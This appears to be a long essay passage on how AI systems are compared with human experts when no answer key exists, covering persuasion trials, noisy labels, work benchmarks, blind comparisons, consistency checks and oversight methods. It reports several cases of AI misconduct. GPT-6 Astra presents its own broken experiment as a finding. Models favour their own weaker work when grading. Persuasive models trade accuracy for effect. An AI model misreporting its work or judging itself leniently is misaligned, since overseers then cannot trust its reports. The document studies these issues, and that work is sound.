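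Paying people does not make them skilled persuaders, but a few studies come closer to comparing machines with professionals. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had about 5,000 Americans read political messages by GPT-4 or by human experts in persuasion. GPT-4's messages were about as effective overall and more effective on some issues. In a separate experiment, run before the 2024 presidential election and published in *Nature* in December 2025, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The researchers put that at roughly four times the effect of political advertisements tested in the two previous elections. Professionals make those advertisements, but viewers can't argue with them, so part of the chatbot's advantage probably comes from conversation, and a good canvasser might have it too.

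The most direct comparison between AI and the best human persuaders is also the least usable. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum whose members publicly credit anyone who changes their mind. In a draft, they reported that the best version of their system ranked above 98 per cent of the forum's expert users. But those experts had chosen their discussions rather than being assigned them at random, and the forum's members had not agreed to take part. After members protested, the researchers did not publish the study.

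Changes in attitude measured right after a conversation may soon fade. In a study of nearly 77,000 British participants, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with some of them a month later and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. They also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate, so people persuaded by a high-scoring model may have come to believe something false.

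All of these experiments used models that are now old. To claim firmly that a current model is better than every human persuader, researchers would still need a measure of the best human performance, and persuasion has no tournament that provides one. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 25 points and the model moved people 2 points further than a star canvasser, researchers would need about 2,450 conversations for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes per conversation, the canvasser would need more than 400 hours.

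## When the measure is human labels or human judgement

Many tests, unlike persuasion experiments, rely on human judgement of what is correct or good, because no game result, laboratory measurement or later event supplies the answer. In some of these tests, people write the answer key in advance, for example by labelling film reviews as positive or negative. In others, people inspect a finished piece of work and decide whether it is good enough, or better than a professional's.

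### Errors in the answer key

Suppose that people have labelled a set of yes-or-no questions and that 95 per cent of their labels are right. A model gives the right answer with probability *m*, and its errors have nothing to do with the errors in the labels. The share of its answers that match the labels is

score = 0.95 × m + 0.05 × (1 − m)

The second term is there because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer.

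| Who answers | Answers that are truly right | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A person as accurate as the labels, with independent errors | 95% | 90.5% |
| A model with independent errors | 99% | 94.1% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 95% |
| A person who errs exactly where the labels err | 95% | 100% |

A perfect performer would score 95 per cent here and, as with the grandmasters' grades for chess moves, only someone who shares the judges' mistakes can score higher.

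The key marks 5.9 per cent of the 99 per cent model's answers wrong, but about five in six of those answers are right. Experts could correct most of the scoring errors by checking only the questions where the model and the labels disagree, provided they can recognise the right answer when they see both candidates. This check misses errors that the model and the labels share, which are rare in this example but may be common in practice.

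Curtis Northcutt and colleagues (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. When the researchers corrected the labels, smaller models often did better than larger ones on the mislabelled items, apparently because the larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

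### Certifying a model without the true answers

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, by Qiongkai Xu, Christian Walder and Chenchen Xu, describes a way to show that a model is more accurate than the average labeller when nobody knows the true answers. The method relies on how often the labellers agree with one another and how often the model agrees with their combined labels.

The labellers' agreement limits how accurate they can be. Suppose two labellers are each right with probability *p*, and that when one is right the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Then both are right at least p² of the time, and whenever both are right they agree. Therefore

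p ≤ √(agreement rate)

If two labellers agree on 81 per cent of the questions, they are right at most 90 per cent of the time. For a larger panel, the limit uses the average agreement over all pairs. The guaranteed version of the limit also includes each labeller's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes it looser for small panels.

The model's agreement with the combined labels, such as a majority vote, gives a minimum for its accuracy. This requires a second assumption, that where the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the wrong one. The model then gains no more points by repeating the combined labels' errors than it loses by answering correctly where they are wrong. If the model's minimum is higher than the labellers' maximum, the model is more accurate than the average labeller.

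With the figures in the first example, two labellers whose errors are independent agree 90.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy is at most 95.1 per cent. The 99 per cent model matches a single labeller only 94.1 per cent of the time, so the method fails to certify it. But the majority vote of three such labellers is right 99.3 per cent of the time, and the model matches it on 98.3 per cent of the questions, which is above even the guaranteed limit for three labellers, 96.8 per cent.

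The researchers tested the method on pictures of 20 to 40 overlapping shapes, where they knew the answers. Ten online workers said which colour was most common in each of 100 pictures, and which shape was most common in each of another 100. They were right 84 per cent of the time on colour and 54 per cent on shape. Both assumptions held, and the method certified the stronger of two models once it used more than four workers for colour and more than six for shape. The second assumption held by a smaller margin for the weaker model on shapes, because that model was right on 58 per cent of the pictures where the human label was wrong.

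The researchers then applied the method to language models that other people had published:

| Task | Guaranteed limit for the average human | Approximate limit | Best model's minimum | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

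The confidence figures allow for chance in which questions were on the test. They use the approximate limit, which leaves out the labellers' agreement with themselves and is guaranteed only if all the labellers are equally accurate. With the guaranteed limit, the same calculation gives a confidence of about 70 per cent for the sentence task and none for the film reviews.

The second assumption is the one most likely to fail, because models usually train on labels from the same kind of people who label the test. The person in the first table who errs exactly where the labels err would get a certified minimum of 100 per cent despite being right only 95 per cent of the time. The assumption is especially doubtful for the sentence task. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple program that saw only the second sentence of each pair could match about 67 per cent of the labels,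 when guessing would match a third. The people who wrote the sentences had habits, such as using "not" or "nobody" in contradictions. A model that learns these habits may also repeat the writers' mistakes.

The first assumption fails if labellers are good at different things. Two specialists might each always be right about their own half of the cases and always wrong about the other's. They would never agree on a yes-or-no question, so the approximate limit would put their accuracy at zero, although each is right half the time. Xu, Walder and Xu recommend collecting a few true answers to test both assumptions, but collecting them is impossible for some tasks. When labellers graded film reviews on a five-grade scale, any two gave a review the same grade only about 44 per cent of the time. Some of them may have been careless, or there may be no fact about whether a mildly amusing review is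 "neutral" or "positive".

Even when both assumptions hold, the certificate covers only the average labeller. A careful labeller on the same panel may be better than the model, and the method cannot identify that person.

### Paid projects and the client's verdict

Few valuable pieces of work can be judged by labels alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) judges whole projects by comparison with the work of a professional who did the same job. Its 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, each include the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. They cover fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few cost over $10,000.

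Evaluators put the machine's version beside the professional's and give it one of three grades:

1. It is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better overall.

Three evaluators grade each project and the majority decides. The "automation rate" is the share of projects with a grade of 2 or 3. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5 per cent, or about six projects. Rejecting many of the failures took little judgement. Across the agents, 18 per cent of the products had corrupted files and 36 per cent were incomplete, for example an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

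Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best reported rate, 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 17.9 per cent for the company's previous Fable model and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An increase from six projects to 99 is far too large to come from changes in evaluators' tastes.

But the rate does not distinguish matching the professional from surpassing them, because grades 2 and 3 count the same. A model that matched the professional on every project would score 100 per cent, and so would one whose work was far better. The professional also scores 100 per cent by definition, because their work is the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief would surely fall short on some projects, so the human score to compare with 41.3 per cent is below 100. The index does not include such a score.

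The standard for each project is also one specialist's paid work, at a median price of $200, and the best people in the field might have done much better. But no single person could match the specialists in all 23 kinds of work. A model could therefore do more of the projects than any one human and still be worse than a good professional at every one of them.

Mazeika and colleagues have a second measure without this ceiling. Evaluators compare two machines' versions of a project, and the results are used to calculate Elo ratings, with the professionals' work fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509. Models could pass 1,000 and still be ranked against each other, as chess engines are, but only while evaluators can tell which of two excellent versions is better. Evaluators in these comparisons chose among three verdicts and agreed only 57 per cent of the time, although they rarely gave opposite verdicts.

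When judging projects for the automation rate, evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but they rejected nearly every project. Two evaluators who each accepted 3 per cent of projects at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the machines' work gets more complex. Evaluators now accept four in ten projects from the best model, so an agreement rate measured today would be much more informative.

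An overall verdict and a checklist can also rank the same work differently. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work whose results Anthropic also lists, Fable 5.2 met 66.1 per cent of the checklist and Claude Opus 5.5 met 61.2, but Opus had the higher Elo rating in head-to-head comparisons, 1,800 to 1,785. Opus and the older Fable 5.1 were almost level on the checklist, but Opus led by 131 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 68 per cent. Either the checklist leaves out something valuable or the judges in the comparisons favour something superficial, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

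### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, graded models by the standard it expects of its own employees. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, first tried to hand over his own tasks to agents, and they failed all of them (*How close is AI to taking my job*). In October 2026, the group gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

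In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders scored models' work using rubrics on which 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Hong et al. consider this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of that work. The rubric items that the models missed also tended to be the hard ones. For instance, models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that anyone could run.

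GPT-6 Astra made what would be an error by anyone's standard. In a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output length so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Another error is closer to a matter of taste. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean one.

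The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports an average of 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82 per cent for Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre.

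Epoch removes tasks that models can do, so "on any task" is a weaker claim than it sounds. It dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that work. If Epoch removed every such task, no model could ever meet the standard on a task in the test. The average scores are a better guide to progress, although they also depend on which tasks remain.

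The employee standard would not reveal a superhuman researcher either, because Epoch's staff, like the grandmasters, would probably mark down ideas whose merits they did not understand. Having the models grade the work would not solve this. Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work, though it was again the staff who judged the human work to be better.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

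Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index know which version is the professional's, and this can change their verdicts. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin (2025) had people compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with versions by GPT-4. When the texts had author labels, some of them false, people's preferences shifted by about 14 percentage points towards the text labelled as human. AI models judging the same passages shifted by 34 points. A fair comparison therefore has to hide who produced each version.

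*GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared models with human experts on office work. Experienced professionals judged unlabelled reports, slides, spreadsheets and other work from a model and from an expert in their own occupation. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of cases. That same autumn, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks were shorter, more precisely specified and mostly involved text and documents, which models handled far better than video or three-dimensional design. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. A grader in a hurry can see good layout at once but may miss a wrong figure.

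For literary writing, whether judges preferred the human or the machine depended on who was judging and how the model had been prepared. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from master's programmes in creative writing compete with three AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors in short passages. Expert judges, who did not know which passages were human, preferred the human writer 83 per cent of the time when the models had only instructions and examples. After a model was trained further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine 62 per cent of the time. Ordinary readers preferred the machine in both conditions.

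The experts' reversal is good evidence that the machine's writing improved at this task, because the same kind of judge had firmly rejected the earlier versions. If experts generally liked machine prose, they would have preferred it in both conditions. The result does not show that the model is superhuman, since its writing was compared with that of trained imitators, not the 50 authors themselves. Passages of a few hundred words also can't show how well the model handles plot or whether its style becomes tiresome over a whole book.

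The ordinary readers' preference is harder to interpret. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-expert readers rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by famous poets. The researchers thought this was because ChatGPT's poems were simpler and easier to understand. If so, the readers were judging the poems on a first reading, and they may get more from a difficult poem after rereading it.

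*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger, 2025) found that whether human or machine translations score higher can depend on the grading procedure. The study compared published human translations with the output of nine translation systems in four language pairs. When students marked and classified individual errors, a standard procedure for ordinary texts, nearly 60 per cent of the human translations scored no better than the machines'. When judges picked the best and worst of several versions, they chose the human translation as best 80 to 100 per cent of the time. The machine translations were more literal, so they may contain fewer errors to mark even when they are dull.

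The researchers concluded that the error-marking procedure was inadequate because it failed to recognise the human translations as better. This was reasonable for the models they tested. But a procedure chosen because it favours humans can't then be used to find out whether a machine has surpassed them. If a later system translated better than the published translators, a procedure that correctly ranked it higher would look inadequate by the same reasoning.

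In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared moral advice from GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The word "perceived" in the title is accurate, because the raters were members of the public who could check the advice only against their own moral views. An adviser who told most people what they already believed would therefore do better on this test than one who was right about something most people get wrong.

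These comparisons all used models that are now old. Current models may well win more of them, but the verdicts would be no easier to interpret.

### When the audience's preference is the standard

One reply is that in some domains there is no difference between better work and work that people like better. A joke that makes nobody laugh is a bad joke, whatever a critic thinks of its construction. If the purpose of a song or a thriller is to please an audience, a blind test of audience preference directly measures how well it does that. On this view, a machine would be superhuman at writing jokes if audiences reliably preferred its jokes to those of every comedian, even if experts disagreed.

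The reply works for entertainment, but it requires a choice of audience. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, the machine with ordinary instructions won with the general public but lost badly with experts. Both groups were right about their own preferences, so the machine was better for the public and worse for the experts. Timing also matters, because people might enjoy a machine's story at first and tire of its mannerisms within days.

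The reply applies only partly to translation. Readers who don't know the original language can judge whether the English is pleasant, but not whether the translator has reversed the meaning of a sentence. The reply applies even less to advice. People often ask for advice because they don't trust their own judgement, and good advice may be unwelcome when they hear it.

Even where preference is a fair standard, judges can be wrong about what they are choosing. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, 2023) found that people underestimated the number of factual errors in answers written in an assertive tone. They wanted accurate answers and thought they were choosing them, so preferring the assertive answer was a mistake by their own standard.

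Developers can also make a model appeal to judges without making it more useful. On the website LMArena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. Meta had optimised that version for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released to the public, it ranked around 32nd.

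## Ways to test a system when no one knows the right answer

People who cannot recognise the best answer may still recognise a contradiction or a specific mistake. Someone with no idea who will win an election can see that two rival candidates can't both have a 60 per cent chance of winning. Researchers have used this kind of partial knowledge to test systems on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

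### Consistency checks in chess

In a consistency check, evaluators ask a system related questions whose true answers, whatever they are, must obey a known rule. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tried this on chess engines, forecasts and legal decisions.

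Their main chess engine was Leela, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Leela examined 400 positions before giving each rating, enough for superhuman play. The researchers then changed the position in ways that should leave its value the same, or very nearly so:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings more than 0.05 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
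|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board with no pawns and no castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, because the other pieces move alike in every direction. A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the whole scale, so Leela was badly wrong about at least one of the two boards in those cases. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero. The move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate, and a beginner could have noticed the problem by comparing the two numbers.

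Such failures get rarer as an engine gets stronger. When Leela examined eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of three to seven. A program that bred difficult boards found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random positions can be misleading.

Later work on Stockfish, the other engine in the study, suggests that these checks stop finding inconsistencies once the engine searches deeply enough. In 2023 another group reported many inconsistencies when Stockfish looked ten half-moves ahead. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced that result in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, then tested deeper searches and positions from real games. Stockfish could still give inconsistent ratings at 20 half-moves. It rated one position from a Magnus Carlsen game at +0.66 pawns for White, but rated the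 same position with the sides exchanged at −2.17 when it should have been −0.66. For each position, though, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers moves, which affects the result when the search stops early. They reasonably call this a feature of the search rather than a bug, but at least one of the two ratings was still wrong. Passing every check also doesn't prove that an engine plays perfectly, even if it searches deeply. For example, an engine that valued a queen at one pawn could pass the rotation and exchange checks on every board.

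Language models have done much worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) had six models, now old, rate 500 pairs of boards without pawns, where one board was the other rotated by 180 degrees. The rotation should not change the rating, so the test did not require knowing which side was ahead. Even the best model rated the two boards within three pawns of each other in only 10.6 per cent of the pairs, and the models often called the rotated board illegal.

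### Forecasts that a bettor could exploit

Probabilities have to obey rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule in 11 per cent of its forecasts and the rewording rule in 12.5 per cent. Forecasts of a quantity that can only rise or only fall, such as the world record for the 100 metres, should move only in that direction over time, but 16 per cent of GPT-4's series of such forecasts strongly violated this rule. GPT-4 also violated Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, 59 per cent of the time.

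The researchers also tested bail decisions, where people may disagree about the right answer even when they know all the facts. They gave an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the criminal records of 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to a suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical one with a worse record, which is clearly wrong even if people disagree about who should get bail.

Different kinds of inconsistency can be compared by how much money they would cost the forecaster. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit, per unit staked, that a bettor could guarantee at the forecaster's odds. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60 per cent chance of happening and a 60 per cent chance of not happening. A bettor bets against each outcome with a stake of £50, collecting £30 now and paying £50 if that outcome occurs. Exactly one of them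 must occur, so the bettor collects £60, pays £50 and keeps £10, or 10 per cent of the total stake.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a similar measure with ten rules, and compared the results with how accurate the forecasts turned out to be. The most informative rule on questions from prediction markets was

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

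Violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error in which lower is better. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. Violations of the negation rule predicted the score much less well, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Some of this association exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

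A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything would pass the negation and rewording checks but fail the rule above, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be why the harder rule was more informative. Satisfying many such rules at once is difficult without some coherent picture of the world, although that picture could still be false.

### Consistent and still wrong

Current models pass the simple checks almost everywhere. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them a harder one. A typical item describes the track record of a news source and asks, in separate conversations, how likely a claim is to be true, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. Suppose a model thinks the source has a 60 per cent chance of being careful, and gives the claim a 90 per cent chance if it is and a 50 per cent chance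 if it isn't. Then its direct answer should be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from such calculations by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

Potash had built the items so that the true probabilities were known, and within every model larger contradictions went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A contradiction is therefore a useful warning of error. Agreement is much less reassuring, because even when a model's two answers nearly matched, its direct answer was off on average by the equivalent of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

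Making a system follow one consistency rule does not necessarily make it follow others, or make it more accurate. In Fluri and colleagues' study, instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut strong violations of the negation rule from 11 to 3 per cent, but violations of the rewording rule rose slightly and those of Bayes' rule did not improve. Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts by betting them against one another. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

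Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with forecasts by GPT-5.1. Adjusting the forecasts just enough to obey every rule improved the Brier score by only 3 per cent. When another language model reconciled them without special training, they became perfectly consistent, but the score got 4 per cent worse. The researchers then trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions before revising its forecasts. This improved the score by 9 per cent and removed more than 80 per cent of the inconsistency. When the small model saw only the forecasts, the score improved by less than 3 per cent. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from evidence in the reasoning, which checking only the final numbers would have missed.

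### Witnesses of error

A long argument can be consistent with the rest of a system's output and still contain a mistake in step 40. There may be no one available who can check the whole argument, but step 40 may be easy to check once someone points to it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose critique-resilient benchmarking, a test based on this difference.

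The central idea is a witness of error, something that proves an answer wrong and that a person can check by looking at only a small part of the answer. A counterexample to one claim in a proof is a witness, as is an input on which a program fails. Not every false answer has a witness. If someone wrongly claims that an object with certain properties exists, there may be no short way to show that it doesn't.

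In the test, AI models write the questions as well as answer them. Each contest between an author and an answerer has two stages:

1. The author writes a question and its own answer. The answerer may object that the question is ambiguous or that the author's answer is wrong. If the objection holds up, the organisers discard the question, so an author gains nothing from impossible questions.
2. The answerer submits an answer or gives up, which counts as a loss. The author then either accepts the answer or criticises it by identifying a specific error. It can also object that missing steps make the answer impossible to check.

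When one model criticises another's answer, the two may debate the criticism for up to five turns each. The other models in the experiment then vote only on the criticism. If the vote is unanimous, it stands. Otherwise, a person decides. An answer counts as correct if no criticism of it has been upheld.

A statistical model converts the results into ratings. It treats each contest as a game between the answerer and the question, with a formula of the same form as Elo's:

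chance that the answer survives = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s − d)</sup>)

Here *s* is the answerer's strength and *d* is the question's difficulty. The results determine both, so nobody has to judge in advance how hard a question is.

### What the mathematics experiment found

Marro and colleagues tried the procedure on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all, and the other seven tried to answer each one, producing 2,464 question-answer pairs. After the first stage, 1,897 contests remained, and the answerer won 1,226 of them. The human adjudicators, who all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, spent about 90 hours on the work.

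The models' ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores on three mathematics contests (1 would mean an identical order). Ratings calculated from some of the questions correctly predicted 92 per cent of the results on the rest, compared with 65 per cent for always guessing the more common result.

These correlations are encouraging but fairly easy to achieve, because almost any sensible test would put GPT-3.5 below GPT-5.2. The four strongest models clustered near the top, and a test for superhuman systems has to separate models like those.

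When weak models replaced the people as final adjudicators, the ranking hardly changed (rank correlations of at least 0.98). Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that people could adjudicate contests between models much stronger than themselves. The individual decisions give this some support, since even GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with the human adjudicators. But the stable ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because people had to settle only 61 claims in the main experiment, and changing some of those decisions could not have moved the ratings far.

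An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. In this experiment, the only critic of an answer was the model that wrote the question, so an answer to one of GPT-3.5's questions had to survive only GPT-3.5's criticism. The models that wrote the questions accepted about two-thirds of the answers without objecting. If the questioner and the answerer shared a misconception, a wrong answer would have counted as right. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this. They define correctness relative to a particular set of critics, a judge and a limit on effort, so a stronger critic may later refute an answer that survives today.

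The researchers have tested the procedure only in mathematics, where the need for it has since shrunk. In February 2026 they argued that formal proof would not solve the problem, partly because proof assistants needed so much human guidance. By the autumn AI agents were writing very large Lean proofs, and a proof checker gives stronger evidence that a proof is correct than a critic's failure to find an error. The procedure may be more useful where errors are easy to check but no formal language covers the subject, such as when a scientific argument rests on a misreading of its data. Nobody has shown that it works there, and the researchers doubt that it extends to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

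### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be quite sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial answers.

Suppose each case has four possible diagnoses, exactly one of which is right, and there is a specialist for each. The organisers send every case to one specialist chosen at random, who says only whether the diagnosis from their own field is correct. With 400 cases, about 100 will reach the right specialist, who confirms the diagnosis. In the other 300 or so, the specialist rules one diagnosis out.

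A system that gives the right diagnosis can never match one that a specialist has correctly ruled out. A system that gives a wrong diagnosis matches it one time in three, because the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong ones. So if the system's diagnosis matches the ruled-out one in 20 of the 300 cases, it is probably wrong in about 60 of them, and its estimated accuracy is 80 per cent. In general, with K options,

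accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of cases in which the system avoids the ruled-out option. Here q is 280/300, and 3 × 280/300 − 2 is again 0.8.

Partial labels carry less information than full ones. In the example, the standard error of the estimate is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 if the right answer were known in all 300 cases. To match the precision of full labels, the organisers would need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many partial labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, that is 3.5 times as many with four options and 11 times as many with ten. The researchers give formulas for combining the partial labels with the confirmed diagnoses, which reduces the number needed. They checked the method on standard benchmarks and, as a proof of concept, on medical and financial questions.

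The random assignment matters because the formula assumes that a specialist is equally likely to rule out each wrong option. If doctors chose their own cases, they might mostly rule out the most tempting wrong diagnoses, and a system that chose those would look worse than it was.

Mistakes by the specialists distort the estimate more. If they wrongly reject the true diagnosis in 2 per cent of the 300 cases, a perfect system matches a rejected diagnosis in those cases, and the formula triples the apparent error, giving an estimated accuracy of 94 per cent. With 20 options, the same 2 per cent would reduce the estimate to 62 per cent. The method therefore depends on specialists who are almost never wrong about their own fields, and it penalises a system for giving a correct diagnosis that they have rejected.

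The panel's combined knowledge also limits the method, which cannot score a system on a disease that none of the four specialists would recognise. If all four examined a case, the one who said yes would identify the right diagnosis, and the method spares the other three that work.

### The limit set by the evaluator's perception

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general argument about what any evaluator can establish from a system's answers. The argument starts from the observation that someone who can't tell two things apart must treat them the same way.

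Suppose an evaluator can tell thrushes from sparrows by their song but can't tell one kind of thrush from another. She plays a recording, and the system has to reply with one that sounds to her like the same bird. Mahran calls this the echo test. A system that can't distinguish a certain thrush from a certain sparrow has to give the same reply to both, so it fails at least once if she plays both.

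A system that can distinguish every species of thrush passes the evaluator's test, and so does one that can only tell thrushes from sparrows. A pass certifies that the system draws at least the distinctions the evaluator draws, though it may draw any number of others. Mahran proves that no other test the evaluator could grade would certify more about the distinctions the system draws.

Playing rarer thrushes would not raise the floor, because all thrushes sound the same to her. Better instructions to the system would not raise it either. Only a sharper evaluator would, and that evaluator can be a group instead of one more gifted person. A second evaluator who confuses thrushes with sparrows but can tell two kinds of thrush apart would help, because together the two can make distinctions that neither can make alone. An additional evaluator adds nothing if the others can already make every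 distinction he can.

The evaluator can also use tools. A mathematician using Lean can tell valid proofs from invalid ones that would look equally convincing to her without it.

The argument is valid under its assumptions, some of which are demanding:

- The system gives the same reply whenever it gets the same input, and remembers nothing from earlier tests. (If it makes random choices, they count as part of the input.)
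- The evaluator tries every input that matters. With a realistic number of inputs nobody can do this, so a real pass certifies a floor only for the inputs tested.
- Two things either sound the same to the evaluator or they don't, with no partial or uncertain differences.
- For everything the evaluator can distinguish, there is a reply that she would accept.

A failure is also ambiguous unless the system is trying to pass and knows which distinctions the evaluator makes. For example, a system might answer a thrush with a sparrow because it wrongly assumed the evaluator couldn't tell them apart.

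The theorem's largest limitation is that it concerns distinctions, not skill. A program that played every recording back would pass the echo test with no knowledge of birds. Telling two illnesses apart is necessary but not sufficient for diagnosing both correctly. Mahran's argument therefore explains why a coarse judge can't recognise the best work, but it doesn't measure how good the work is.

### Showing superiority or only exposing mistakes

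Showing that a machine is superhuman requires only a lower bound on its ability that is above the best human, not an upper bound. A person judging alone can't certify a lower bound above their own level, but a panel can do better with a test that combines every distinction its members can make. A system that passes draws more distinctions than any single member does.

Consistency checks expose mistakes with little effort and without an answer key, and they can flag the answers that most need a second look. But they don't establish even a minimum level of accuracy. People are notoriously inconsistent about probabilities, so a machine could easily contradict itself less than the best human forecaster and still make worse forecasts.

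Critique-resilient benchmarking could compare machines with people if leading mathematicians answered the same questions and faced the same critics. No people answered questions in Marro and colleagues' experiment, so its ratings only rank the models against one another. If mathematicians took part, a higher rating for a machine would show that its answers were harder to refute than theirs. Its answers would not necessarily be correct more often, because critics might miss more errors in the machine's longer or less familiar arguments.

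Partitioned supervision is the best of these methods for showing superiority, because it estimates accuracy itself. It needs no answer key, like the method for certifying classifiers from noisy labels, but it can also score a named individual. The organisers could collect diagnoses from the best general diagnosticians and from the machine, and score both against the same specialists' rejections. With four options, about 550 partial labels for each would be enough to separate an accuracy of 80 per cent from one of 70 per cent by two standard errors. Such a result could show that the machine was better than any one doctor across the whole range of cases. Showing that it was also better than the specialists in their own fields would require evidence that did not come from them, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness.

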